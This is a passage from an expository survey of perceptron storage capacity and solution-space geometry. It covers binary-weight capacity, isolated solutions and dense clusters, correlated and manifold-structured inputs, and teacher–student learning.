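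A full proof of the prediction took 37 years. In 1998 Jeong Han Kim and James Roche proved only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that solutions exist below 0.833, and Huang showed that none exist above it. Both proofs avoid the inflated average by fixing an estimate of the average solution and counting solutions around it. Each assumed that a certain explicit function never rises above zero, which ordinary numerical calculations supported but did not prove. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, completed the proof by checking both functions with interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

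On the sphere, typical solutions become more similar as the load rises and coincide at the capacity. But with binary weights, two typical solutions still differ in about 22 percent of their weights at the capacity.

### Typical solutions are isolated

Even at low loads, a typical solution of the binary perceptron has no other solution nearby. Krauth and Mézard's analysis suggested this, and Gong and Li (2026) proved it in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. They showed that for every positive load there is a fraction $\delta>0$ such that all but a vanishing share of the solutions have no other solution within $\delta N$ weight changes. Physicists call this strong freezing.

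A rough estimate shows why this happens. Changing $k$ of the $N$ weights shifts the weighted sum for each example by an amount of order $\sqrt k$, while the sum itself is of order $\sqrt N$, so each example changes sides with probability of order $\sqrt{k/N}$. The chance that none of the $\alpha N$ examples changes sides is about $e^{-c\alpha\sqrt{kN}}$ for some constant $c$. There are only about $e^{k\ln(N/k)}$ ways to choose the $k$ weights, which is too few to compensate when $k/N$ is small enough. With 1,000 weights and 500 examples, changing one weight misclassifies about 2 percent of the examples, or ten on average. The chance that it misclassifies none is about one in 26,000, and there are only 1,000 weights to try.

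This estimate applies when the weight vector is chosen first and the data are then drawn to fit it. Applying it to a typical solution of ordinary random data is harder, because the total number of solutions varies so much from one data set to another. Gong and Li draw the number of examples from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of examples that rule out different sets of weight vectors independent. Since adding an example can only remove solutions, a standard inequality about correlations then lets them bound the share of solutions with close neighbors without knowing the total number of solutions.

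### Algorithms find rare solutions

Efficient algorithms can fit random data with binary weights, though this would seem hopeless if every solution were isolated, since nothing near a solution would help locate it. One such algorithm, by Jo and Lee, goes through the weights in order, reading the corresponding component of every example and permanently fixing each weight's sign. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, note that this algorithm provably succeeds at every load below 0.327. They call algorithms of this kind "online", and no online algorithm succeeds at loads above 0.367.

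In 2015, Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and others proposed that algorithms succeed by finding dense, well-connected clusters that contain an exponentially small share of the solutions. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly later proved that at small loads such a cluster exists and stretches across almost the whole cube.

The explanation also requires that algorithms cannot find the isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026). An algorithm is stable if a small change in the data changes its output only slightly, and they showed that stable algorithms find an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. Li and Schoenbach proved a stronger result for online algorithms, whose chance of finding an isolated solution goes to zero as $N$ grows, at any load and with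 unlimited computing time. When an online algorithm has only a few signs left to choose, the possible ways of completing the weights differ only in those few places, so at most one of them can be an isolated solution. The algorithm must therefore guess every remaining sign correctly before it has seen all the data. Jo and Lee's algorithm must be finding atypical solutions.

### Measuring the dense clusters

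Local entropy makes these clusters visible. Around a typical solution the calculated value is negative at small distances, which means that there are no solutions there. To reach the rare clusters, Zecchina and Perrupato describe a calculation that gives more weight to solutions with many neighbors:

$$\mathcal F(d,y)=-\frac{1}{Ny}\Big\langle\ln\sum_{\tilde w}\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)^{\,y}\Big\rangle ,$$

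where the sum runs over all solutions $\tilde w$, and $\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)$ is the number of solutions at distance $d$ from $\tilde w$. At $y=0$ every solution counts equally. The larger $y$ is, the more the sum favors crowded neighborhoods. The average local entropy of the favored solutions is

$$S(d,y)=-\frac{\partial\,(y\mathcal F)}{\partial y}.$$

Raising $y$ until the number of favored solutions is no longer exponential in $N$ selects the densest neighborhoods. These neighborhoods have positive local entropy at small distances for every load below the capacity, so dense regions exist as long as there are solutions.

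Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, explained which solutions make up these regions. They sampled solutions with a positive margin and counted the solutions around them that had a margin of at least zero. A positive margin guarantees some close neighbors because, if the inputs consist of $+1$s and $-1$s, changing $k$ weights lowers each stability by at most $2k/\sqrt N$. With 1,000 weights and a margin of 0.4, changing any six weights still leaves a solution.

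At a load of 0.5, the largest possible margin is about 0.42. Typical solutions with any positive margin have exponentially many neighbors. At margins below about 0.03, a dense ball of solutions surrounds a typical solution, followed by a range of distances with no solutions. Between 0.03 and 0.04, that range contains some solutions, but fewer than at shorter distances. Above 0.04, the number of solutions rises steadily with distance. Baldassi and colleagues also ran an algorithm designed to seek dense regions, on networks with 2,001 weights. The solutions it found had slightly more neighbors than typical maximum-margin solutions have in theory.

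High-margin solutions are much rarer than ordinary ones but closer together. Two solutions with the same high margin are still isolated from each other unless one also counts the lower-margin solutions between them. A dense region is thus a union of neighborhoods around many high-margin solutions.

### The break-up of the clusters and the overlap gap

As the load rises, the margins shrink and the neighborhoods stop merging. The weighted calculation puts this change at a load of about 0.77. Above that load, the local entropy of the densest regions no longer rises steadily with distance, and Zecchina and Perrupato report a conjecture that the clusters break into disconnected pieces. A simpler calculation that uses only typical maximum-margin solutions puts the change at about 0.73, and neither value has been proved. Baldassi and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the simpler calculation's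 restriction to these solutions, because the densest neighborhoods may lie around others.

The break-up matters to algorithms because it may create an overlap gap, meaning that any two solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. The gap must hold for rare solutions too, so the isolation of typical solutions is not enough. As long as a dense cluster stretches across the cube, it contains pairs at intermediate distances, so there is no gap.

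A gap between solutions can make the problem hard for stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Suppose we run such an algorithm on one random data set, then replace the data little by little with fresh random numbers until none of the original is left, running the algorithm again after each small change. The first and last outputs are unrelated, so they are far apart. Because the output moves in small steps, at least one output along the way lies at an intermediate distance from the first. If there is a gap, meaning that no solution to any of these data sets lies at an intermediate distance from a solution to the first data set, the algorithm must fail on at least one of them. Each is an ordinary random data set, so the algorithm cannot be reliable.

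This argument does not apply to algorithms whose output can jump after a small change in the data. Li and Schoenbach also point out that a gap does not always make a problem hard. For the binary perceptron, part of the evidence for a barrier is that, according to Malatesta, nobody has found an algorithm that fits random data above the load at which the dense region stops extending to large distances. He adds that this load and the one where the gap opens are too close together to tell which of them stops the algorithms.

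| Load | What happens in the binary perceptron with random labels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 to 0.367 | Online algorithms stop succeeding somewhere in this range | Proof by Jo and Lee |
| About 0.73 | Neighborhoods of maximum-margin solutions no longer extend to large distances | Replica calculation |
| About 0.75 | A range of distances with no solutions opens around maximum-margin solutions | Replica calculation |
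| About 0.77 | The densest clusters break up | Replica calculation and conjecture |
| 0.833 | The last solutions disappear | Proof |

### A star-shaped solution space

Most networks have continuous weights, so a solution can have neighbors arbitrarily close to it, and the main question is whether distant solutions are connected. This is easy to answer for the standard perceptron on the sphere, because its solution space is convex and all solutions are therefore connected. The question is harder if the margin $\kappa$ is negative, which means that an example counts as satisfied even if its stability is somewhat below zero. Each example then removes a cap smaller than half of the sphere, and the shortest path between two solutions may cross a missing cap.

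Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, calculated when this happens. They drew a straight line between two solutions and projected it onto the sphere. The points between the solutions lie inside the sphere, so the projection lengthens them, which multiplies every stability at a given point by the same factor. At the midpoint between two solutions 60 degrees apart, the factor is 1.15. Suppose the margin, the lowest stability allowed, is $-0.5$, and an example has exactly that stability at both solutions. At the midpoint its stability is $-0.58$, so the midpoint is not a solution. With a positive margin, the lengthening would raise the example's stability instead.

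In general, if the two solutions have margins $k_1$ and $k_2$ and overlap $p$, the whole path consists of solutions when

$$(1-\gamma)k_1+\gamma k_2\;\ge\;\kappa\,\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^2+\gamma^2+2\gamma(1-\gamma)p}$$

for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The left side is the lowest stability that an example can have on the straight line, and the square root is the length of the point on that line relative to the radius of the sphere. Two typical solutions both have the minimum margin $\kappa$. Since the square root is less than 1 between the ends and $\kappa$ is negative, the condition fails everywhere between them.

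Solutions with a larger margin are better connected. For $\kappa=-0.5$ and a load of 1, a solution with a margin above about $-0.17$ has a direct path without errors to almost every other solution. Annesi and colleagues call these solutions the kernel. Two typical solutions are therefore connected by a path that bends once, in the kernel. Annesi and colleagues call the space star-shaped because the kernel is like the center of a star and typical solutions are like its tips. A larger region surrounds the kernel, and any two solutions in it have a direct path between them.

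In simulations, stochastic gradient descent with a logistic-type loss ended up in this larger region. Networks trained from separate random starting points had no barrier between them as soon as they fitted the data. The classic perceptron algorithm with small steps found less robust solutions, with many examples just above the limit. These solutions lost their direct paths to the center at a lower load than typical solutions did. The star shape breaks down as the load rises, close to the point where replica symmetry stops being a valid assumption. Based on a calculation of how spheres fit inside the solution space, *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2025) suggests that the space may then consist of many disconnected pieces, or of one large connected part with small isolated regions beside it.

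The solution spaces of larger networks show signs of the same shape. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) extends the finding to a network with a hidden layer. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) presents evidence for deep networks, provided that one may first reorder the units within each layer, which changes the weights but not the function. A single trained solution can also have a lot of room around it. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (2023), Jules, Brener and colleagues trained a network with 900 weights on 300 Gaussian inputs with random labels, then added random noise to the weights. The size of the resulting fluctuations in the loss showed that only 20 to 60 directions in weight space were constrained. That number depended on how many examples lay close to a boundary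 between classes.

### What the theory assumes about the data

Apart from Cover's count and the experiments on trained networks, these results assume that the examples are independent of one another, as are the components of each input. The exact distribution of the components matters less. Shmalo's value for the capacity also holds for inputs made of $+1$s and $-1$s, and for other independent components with mean 0, variance 1 and no heavy tails. Gong and Li's proof of isolation needs only the mean and the variance. These theorems do not cover photographs, because neighboring pixels are not independent.

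Cover's count requires only that the inputs avoid special alignments, so a perceptron's capacity for coin-flip labels is still 2 when the inputs are correlated. But the count gives only the number of regions, and correlations can change their sizes, as in the example of the narrow and wide wedges. Correlations may also change the margins that a perceptron can achieve.

The labels must also be independent of the inputs. Otherwise, multiplying each input by its label would change the distribution. If a teacher perceptron sets the labels, for example, the products all have a positive overlap with the teacher's weights, and the thresholds change. For binary weights, Zecchina and Perrupato report that the clusters break up at a load of about 1.1 and that the teacher is the only solution above about 1.25.

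## How does structure in the inputs change how many examples a network can fit?

A perceptron with $N$ weights can fit about $2N$ examples if their labels are set by coin flips. If the labels depend on the inputs, correlations between the inputs can raise or lower this number. The simplest example of such correlations is pairs of near-identical inputs.

### Pairs of near-identical inputs

Suppose that $P$ examples come in $P/2$ pairs. The two inputs in each pair are nearly identical, and inputs from different pairs are unrelated.

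If both members of every pair have the same label, a weight vector that fits one member almost always fits the other. Each pair acts as a single example, so the perceptron can fit $2N$ pairs, or $P=4N$ examples.

Now suppose that the labels in every pair differ, so that $x$ has the label $+1$ and its near-twin $x'$ has the label $-1$. The weights must satisfy $w\cdot x>0$ and $w\cdot x'<0$. These two sums differ only by $w\cdot(x-x')$, which is tiny, so both must be close to zero. The weight vector must therefore be almost perpendicular to $x$, which uses up one dimension of weight space per pair and leaves $N-P/2$. The boundary must also have $x$ and $x'$ on the correct sides, which requires $w\cdot(x-x')>0$. This is an ordinary example with the input $x-x'$ and the label $+1$. The perceptron has to fit $P/2$ such examples in the remaining dimensions, so at capacity

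$$\frac P2=2\Big(N-\frac P2\Big),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P=\frac{4N}{3}.$$

With coin-flip labels, about half of the pairs disagree. These $P/4$ pairs use up $P/4$ dimensions, and every pair still leaves one ordinary example to fit. The condition becomes $P/2=2(N-P/4)$, so the two effects cancel and $P=2N$, which matches Cover's count.

A capacity of $2N$ means that each random example uses up half a dimension on average, so the three results differ in how many dimensions each pair uses up.

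| Labels within a pair | Dimensions used per pair | Capacity in examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same | ½ | $4N$ |
| Different | 1½ | $4N/3$ |
| Coin flips | 1 on average | $2N$ |

López, Schröder and Opper (1995), in *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, derived these limits and used Gardner's method to calculate the capacity for pairs at any angle:

$$\alpha_c=\left(\frac14+\frac{\phi}{2\pi}\right)^{-1}.$$

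Here $\phi$ is the angle between the two inputs if they have the same label, and 180 degrees minus that angle if their labels differ. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the capacity is $2.4N$ with equal labels and about $1.7N$ with different ones. Simulations with 100 weights matched the formula.

López and colleagues wanted to explain a puzzling result from other researchers, who had trained a perceptron to predict the next number in a random sequence from the previous $N$ numbers. Its capacity was about $1.82N$ for sequences of $+1$s and $-1$s and $1.88N$ for Gaussian numbers. Although every number was random, the labels and inputs were not independent, because each number was first a label and then part of later inputs. López and colleagues suggested looking for similar inputs with different labels in such problems.

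The capacity cannot fall below $N$ as long as the inputs have no special alignments, because $N$ weights can always satisfy $N$ independent linear equations. In the worst case, a group of $m$ examples uses up $m-\tfrac12$ dimensions, so the capacity approaches $N$ as $m$ grows.

### Coin-flip labels on correlated inputs

With coin-flip labels, correlations between input components change a perceptron's capacity only if the inputs don't span every dimension. Shinzato and Kabashima (2007), in *Perceptron capacity revisited*, calculated that if the inputs span only $cN$ of the $N$ dimensions, the capacity is $2cN$, however unevenly the variance is spread over those dimensions. If a tenth of the pixels are black in every image, the capacity is $1.8N$. A direction with very little variance adds as much capacity as any other, although a solution that relies on it has a small margin.

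Continuous weights can compensate for such correlations. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the inputs, then $w\cdot Ax=(A^{\top}w)\cdot x$, so a solution for the original inputs can be converted into one for the transformed inputs by changing the weights. Weights restricted to $+1$ and $-1$ do not allow this. For binary weights, Shinzato and Kabashima calculated a capacity of 0.940 when the inputs are random but exactly perpendicular to one another, compared with 0.833 for independent inputs. The 0.940 value is unproven, since their calculation assumes replica symmetry, which breaks down above a load of about 0.81. However, extrapolating from an exhaustive search with up to 20 weights gave 0.938.

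### Groups of inputs that share a label

A class usually contains many variants of the same object, such as photographs of a cat from different angles. Rotondo and colleagues extended the result for pairs to groups of $k$ inputs that must share a label. The capacity, now in groups per weight, is approximately

$$\alpha_c=\Big[\frac12+\sum_{l=2}^{k}\big(1-\tilde\Psi_l\big)\Big]^{-1},$$

where $\tilde\Psi_l$ is the probability that a random boundary with $l-1$ members of the group on one side has the next member on that side too. The first member costs half a dimension, and each further member costs the probability that a boundary separates it from the earlier ones. Near-identical members cost almost nothing. Unrelated members cost half a dimension each, as if they were separate examples.

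Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, studied groups with infinitely many members. For example, as a dog turns or moves closer, the activity of a population of neurons in the brain traces out a continuous set of points, which they call a perceptual manifold. They consider $P$ manifolds, each confined to $D$ dimensions, and give all the points on each manifold the same coin-flip label. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which a perceptron can typically separate the manifolds by label.

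If the manifolds shrink to points, the capacity is 2. In the opposite limit, each manifold fills an endless line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space. The weighted sum would change sign somewhere on it unless the weight vector were perpendicular to all $D$ of its directions. The $P$ manifolds therefore use up $PD$ dimensions. In the remaining $N-PD$ dimensions, each manifold reduces to a single point, so

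$$P=2(N-PD),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac PN=\frac{1}{D+\frac12}.$$

The pairs with different labels are the case $D=1$. Reversing the sign of $x'$ reverses its required label, so $x$ and $-x'$ must lie on the same side of the boundary. Because they point in almost opposite directions, the line segment between them passes so close to the origin that it behaves like an infinite line. The formula gives two thirds of a pair per weight, or $4N/3$ examples.

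Manifolds of finite size have capacities between these limits. For $D=100$ the limits are 0.01 and 2, so a useful estimate needs to know more about the shape. Chung and colleagues use the weight vector with the largest margin, which is a weighted sum of one point from each manifold, called its anchor point. The anchor point depends on how the other manifolds are oriented. Their influence acts like a random Gaussian vector $t$ with $D$ components, plus one further Gaussian number for the direction of the manifold's center. Let $\tilde s$ be the offset of the anchor point from the center, as a fraction of the center's distance from the origin, and let $\hat s$ be a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The manifold radius and dimension are

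$$R_M^2=\big\langle\|\tilde s\|^2\big\rangle,\qquad D_M=\big\langle(t\cdot\hat s)^2\big\rangle,$$

where the brackets average over the Gaussian numbers. For a ball, $\hat s$ points directly away from $t$, and $D_M$ equals $D$. For a thin cigar, the anchor point usually lies at one end, so only one component of $t$ matters and $D_M$ is close to 1. Chung and colleagues also give the example of an ellipsoid with 200 axes, ten of them ten times as long as the rest. Its dimension is about 14 when it is small, and approaches 200 as it grows.

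If $D_M$ is above about 5, the capacity is approximately

$$\alpha_M\approx\alpha_c\!\left(\frac{R_M\sqrt{D_M}}{\sqrt{1+R_M^2}}\right),$$

where $\alpha_c(\kappa)$ is Gardner's capacity for points with margin $\kappa$. The point of the manifold closest to the boundary is about $R_M\sqrt{D_M}$ closer than the center, so the centers need that much extra margin. With a radius of 0.1 and a dimension of 100, the required margin is about 1 and the capacity about 0.52. Although the manifolds extend over only a tenth of their distance from the origin, they reduce the capacity to about a quarter of its value for points.

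### Counting the labelings that respect the groups

The capacity describes a typical labeling, but some labelings may still have solutions above it. To count them for pairs, Rotondo and colleagues add one pair at a time, as in Cover's proof. If $C(p,N)$ is the average number of labelings of $p$ pairs that a perceptron can produce without splitting any pair, then

$$C(p+1,N)=\Psi\,C(p,N)+C(p,N-1)+(1-\Psi)\,C(p,N-2),$$

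where $\Psi$ is the probability that a random boundary does not split a given pair. For identical inputs $\Psi=1$, and the equation becomes Cover's.

Cover's count keeps growing as examples arrive. Rotondo, Pastore and Gherardi (2020) found in *Beyond the storage capacity* that the count for pairs, where both inputs must get the same label, rises to a peak and then falls toward zero. With two weights, a pair of inputs 10 degrees apart rules out every weight vector whose boundary passes between them, which removes two 10-degree arcs from the circle of possible directions. As more pairs arrive at random angles, the arcs eventually cover the whole circle, so every boundary splits at least one pair. The count can't fall to zero for single points, because any weight vector produces some labeling of them.

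Structured data therefore have a second threshold that random data lack. For pairs 18 degrees apart, $\Psi$ is 0.9 and the capacity is about 1.7 pairs per weight. Above this capacity, a perceptron can produce only a vanishing share of the labelings that keep pairs together. But the number it can produce still grows exponentially with $N$ up to a load of about 47 pairs per weight, according to the formula. Above this second threshold, even the average number vanishes.

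The two thresholds belong to different satisfiability problems, which ask whether any setting of the weights meets a list of constraints. At the capacity, the weights must match labels chosen at random in advance. At the higher threshold, the labels are free, and the weights only have to give both inputs in each pair the same label. The transition is also sharper at the higher threshold, where the range of loads over which it happens shrinks like $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ at the capacity.

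A few data sets with many such labelings can inflate the average, so a typical data set may run out of them at a load well below 47. It can't run out at a higher load, because an average far below one means most data sets have none. Rotondo and colleagues tested the prediction by sampling, but only with three weights.

The same effect may appear with ordinary points if the boundary must keep a margin from them. Requiring a margin of $\kappa$ is equivalent to replacing each point with a ball of radius $\kappa$ that the boundary must not cut. An approximate calculation also gives a threshold in this case, even when the labels are random.

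These counts could also matter for predicting test error. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, recall a theorem that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between test and training error is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathcal H(2P)+\ln\frac2\delta\big)}{P}},$$

where $\mathcal H(2P)$ is the logarithm of the average number of labelings that the model can produce on $2P$ examples. The usual estimates of $\mathcal H$ keep growing with $P$, and for large networks they make the bound too loose to be useful. Pastore and colleagues argue that the falling count is a sign of low test error. However, the theorem counts every labeling that the model can produce, including those that split groups. The smaller count would tighten the bound only if something guaranteed that the trained model kept each group together.

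### Manifold capacity inside trained networks

The inner layers of a deep network turn each image into a list of numbers, so the images of one class form a group of points in every layer. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) used these groups to find where in a network memorization takes place. They shuffled some of the labels of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a VGG-16 network without regularization until it fitted nearly all the labels. For each layer, they calculated the manifold capacity, radius and dimension from 50 images per class. They analyzed the images with shuffled labels twice, grouping them first by the labels used in training and then by their true classes. If the images in a group have nothing in common, each group takes up 25 dimensions, so the capacity cannot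 fall below 1/25, or 0.04.

When test accuracy peaked during training, the capacity for the shuffled labels was still close to this floor in every layer. When the same images were grouped by true class, capacity rose with depth, as it did for new images. The network assigned many of them to their true classes, although training pushed it toward the wrong ones. By the end of training, the capacity for the shuffled labels had risen sharply in the last few layers, where the radius and dimension of the groups with the same shuffled label had fallen. The capacity for the true classes had dropped in those layers, and the geometry of the early layers had barely changed.

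Stephenson and colleagues then reset a single layer of the fully trained network to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting the last convolutional layer recovered more than 90 percent of the best test accuracy, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone because it shows that changing one late layer is enough to undo most of the damage.

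Early layers did not learn from the shuffled labels because the shuffled images' contributions to the gradient mostly canceled at first, while those of the correctly labeled images added up. Small gradients were not the cause, since the gradients in these layers remained large until well after memorization.

Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width with 10 percent of the labels randomized. Test accuracy dropped at intermediate widths and then recovered, a pattern called double descent. The dimension of the groups formed by new images rose and fell over the same range of widths, while their radius changed steadily in one direction.

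### Correlated groups and nonlinear classifiers

The original theory assumes that the manifolds have random positions and orientations, but classes such as cats and dogs resemble each other. In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) calculated how such correlations affect capacity for spheres. If the directions in which different spheres extend have correlation $\lambda$, the capacity changes as if each radius were multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. If the centers have correlation $\psi$, it changes as if their distances from the origin were multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\psi}$, which makes the spheres harder to separate.

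When all groups vary along the same direction, a weight vector perpendicular to it removes the effect of that variation for every group at once, and this uses up only one dimension. Spheres that all extend in the same directions are therefore as easy to separate as points. Correlated inputs can increase the capacity even when the groups have random labels, as long as the correlations are in the variation within groups. On a ResNet-50 image network, the corrected theory matched direct simulations, while an older approximation gave values that were much too high in the later layers.

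Manifold capacity also measures only what a single flat boundary can separate. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (Mignacco, Chou and Chung, 2024) uses $K$ fixed boundaries to divide the input space into $2^K$ regions, each with its own perceptron. If the fixed boundaries are perpendicular to one another, each region receives an equal share of random points and its perceptron can fit $2N$ of them, for a total of $2^{K+1}N$. The perceptrons have $2^K N$ weights in total, so the capacity per weight is still 2.

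In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the capacity for a single perceptron stayed almost flat until the last layers, but the capacity with as few as two regions changed in the early layers too. A single perceptron was enough to separate 0.1 classes per dimension at the final layer, while the first hidden layer needed 16 regions. The flat early-layer results of Stephenson and colleagues may therefore partly reflect changes that a linear measure misses. Their experiment of resetting one layer's weights does not have this weakness, because it measures test accuracy directly.

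## What changes when the labels follow a rule?

In the manifold calculations, all the points in a group share a label, but that label is still chosen at random. If a rule sets the labels instead, solutions can exist at any load, and some predict new labels better than others. The simplest case is a teacher perceptron that labels random inputs, because the inputs have no structure of their own.

### A teacher and random inputs

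For a perceptron with two weights, ten random inputs divide the plane of possible weights into 20 wedges, which average 18 degrees. All the weights in a wedge give the inputs the same labels. Coin flips can produce 1,024 labelings, but the perceptron can fit only 20 of them, one per wedge. It can always fit labels from a teacher perceptron, because the teacher's own weights lie in one of the wedges. That wedge averages about 33 degrees, because a teacher with a random direction is more likely to fall in a wide wedge than in a narrow one. Each new example either leaves the wedge unchanged or cuts off part of it, so the remaining solutions get closer to the teacher's direction as examples are added.

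We can't tell from the examples which solution is the teacher. If every weight vector was equally likely to be the teacher before we saw the examples, every solution is equally likely to be the teacher afterward. The teacher is therefore a typical solution, and its surroundings look like those of other typical solutions.

The teacher–student setting makes it easy to check whether typical solutions are still isolated when the weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. The rough estimate of isolation for coin-flip labels assumed that the weight vector is chosen first and the data are generated afterward. The teacher–student setting generates data in this order, so the estimate applies directly to the teacher.

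The calculation extends to candidates further away. If a candidate differs from the teacher in a fraction $d$ of the weights, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies $\cos\theta=1-2d$, and they disagree on a random input with probability $\theta/\pi$. The average number of solutions at distance $d$ is then roughly

$$\exp\Big\{N\Big[-d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d)+\alpha\ln\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

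Above a load of about 1.45, the exponent is negative at every distance, so for almost every data set the teacher is the only solution. The last other solutions to disappear differ from the teacher in about 15 percent of the weights and would misclassify a quarter of new inputs. With binary weights, the solution space therefore does not shrink smoothly to a point.

As in the storage problem, rare data sets with many solutions inflate the average, so the typical threshold is lower. Zecchina and Perrupato put it at about 1.25.

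| Load at which | Coin-flip labels | Teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The densest clusters break up (conjecture) | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| No solution remains, or only the teacher | 0.833 | 1.25 |

The rule raises both thresholds by 40 to 50 percent, but Zecchina and Perrupato describe the geometry of the solutions as qualitatively similar in the two settings. Most solutions are isolated, while rare solutions form dense clusters at every load up to the final threshold. These clusters have a practical importance that they lack in the storage problem, because their solutions predict new labels better than typical solutions do.

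### How far the weights must move

In the earlier example of three inputs, a teacher with a random direction gives all three the same label one time in three if the inputs are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If they are at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, it does so 89 percent of the time, because the two wide wedges of directions that give all three the same label cover 320 of the 360 degrees. Rules of this kind usually give similar inputs the same label, and such labels are easier to fit.

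Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this into a formula. They studied a network with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units and trained only the first layer, by gradient descent on the squared loss. In such a network each weight moves very little, so the outputs change almost linearly with the weights. A matrix $K$ then determines how training proceeds. For inputs of length 1, its entries are

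$$K_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j\;\frac{\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)}{2\pi}.$$

The fraction is the probability that a random ReLU unit is active on both inputs. When an entry is large, a weight change that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other.

If $y$ is the list of labels, the weights must move a distance of about

$$\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}$$

from their starting point to fit them. Consider two inputs about 13 degrees apart, for which, apart from an overall factor of one half,

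$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared distance $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ is $2/1.9\approx1.05$ for the labels $(1,1)$ and $2/0.1=20$ for the labels $(1,-1)$. Labels chosen by coin flip are equal half the time and opposite half the time, so their average squared distance is about 10.5.

Fitting opposite labels takes a large weight change because the network's output has nearly the same gradient on both inputs. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be these gradients. Each has length 1, and their inner product is 0.9. The weight change $\delta$ must satisfy $z_1\cdot\delta=1$ and $z_2\cdot\delta=-1$, and the smallest such change runs along $z_1-z_2$. A step in this direction barely changes either output, so the weights must move a distance of $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. Pairs with different labels used up more of a perceptron's capacity for much the same reason.

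This difference can arise only when the inputs are structured. If the inputs are all perpendicular to one another, $K$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and every list of $+1$s and $-1$s is equally hard to fit, whether it comes from a rule or from coin flips.

The same matrix determines the speed of training. If $K$ has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, Arora and colleagues prove that the distance between the outputs and the labels after $k$ steps is close to

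$$\sqrt{\sum_i(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i\cdot y)^2}.$$

In the example, the labels $(1,1)$ lie along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9, and $(1,-1)$ along one with eigenvalue 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step leaves 5 percent of the error for equal labels and 95 percent for opposite ones. Reducing the error to 1 percent of its starting value takes 2 steps for equal labels and 90 for opposite ones.

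Arora and colleagues computed $K$ for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue took much longer to fit than either the true or the random labels. The difference in how true and random labels align with the eigenvectors accounts for the slower training on random labels that Zhang and colleagues had observed.

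The distance also limits the test error. The Rademacher complexity of the whole network is about 1, which guarantees nothing, but the functions within a distance $B$ of the starting weights have a complexity of only about $B/\sqrt{2P}$. From this Arora and colleagues derive a bound on the test loss, for losses between 0 and 1, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{P}}$$

plus a term that shrinks as $P$ grows. For coin-flip labels, the average of $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ is the sum of $1/\lambda_i$. The eigenvalues add up to $P/2$, so this sum is at least $2P$ and the bound is at least 2, which is useless, as it should be. For a linear rule $y=\beta\cdot x$ with $\beta$ of length 1, the cost never exceeds 9, however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples, the main term is then at most 0.04. In the experiments, the measure rose with the share of random labels and almost matched the trend of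 the test error.

These theorems apply only to networks much wider than any in use. The required width grows with the seventh power of the number of examples, which for 1,000 examples is a factor of $10^{21}$. The theorems also describe a network whose matrix $K$ stays the same throughout training, so it cannot learn new features that would make a difficult rule easier to learn.

### Inputs and labels from the same hidden variables

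Alignment between inputs and labels would arise naturally if both depended on the same few variables, in the way that the angle and shape of a handwritten digit affect both its pixels and our reading of it. Goldt and colleagues built this into their hidden manifold model. To make an example, they draw $D$ independent Gaussian numbers $c_1,\dots,c_D$, the hidden or latent variables. The $N$ input components are

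$$x_i=f\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^{D}c_rF_{ri}\Big),$$

where $F$ is a fixed matrix and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as the sign. A teacher network with one hidden layer computes the label from the latent variables $c$. The student sees only $x$.

Learning begins much as it does with independent inputs. The student's hidden units all learn roughly the same thing at first, and the test error plateaus. The units then specialize, each coming to match one of the teacher's. As a result, a large network at first performs like one with a single hidden unit, and only later makes use of its other units. Goldt and colleagues found the same sequence in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

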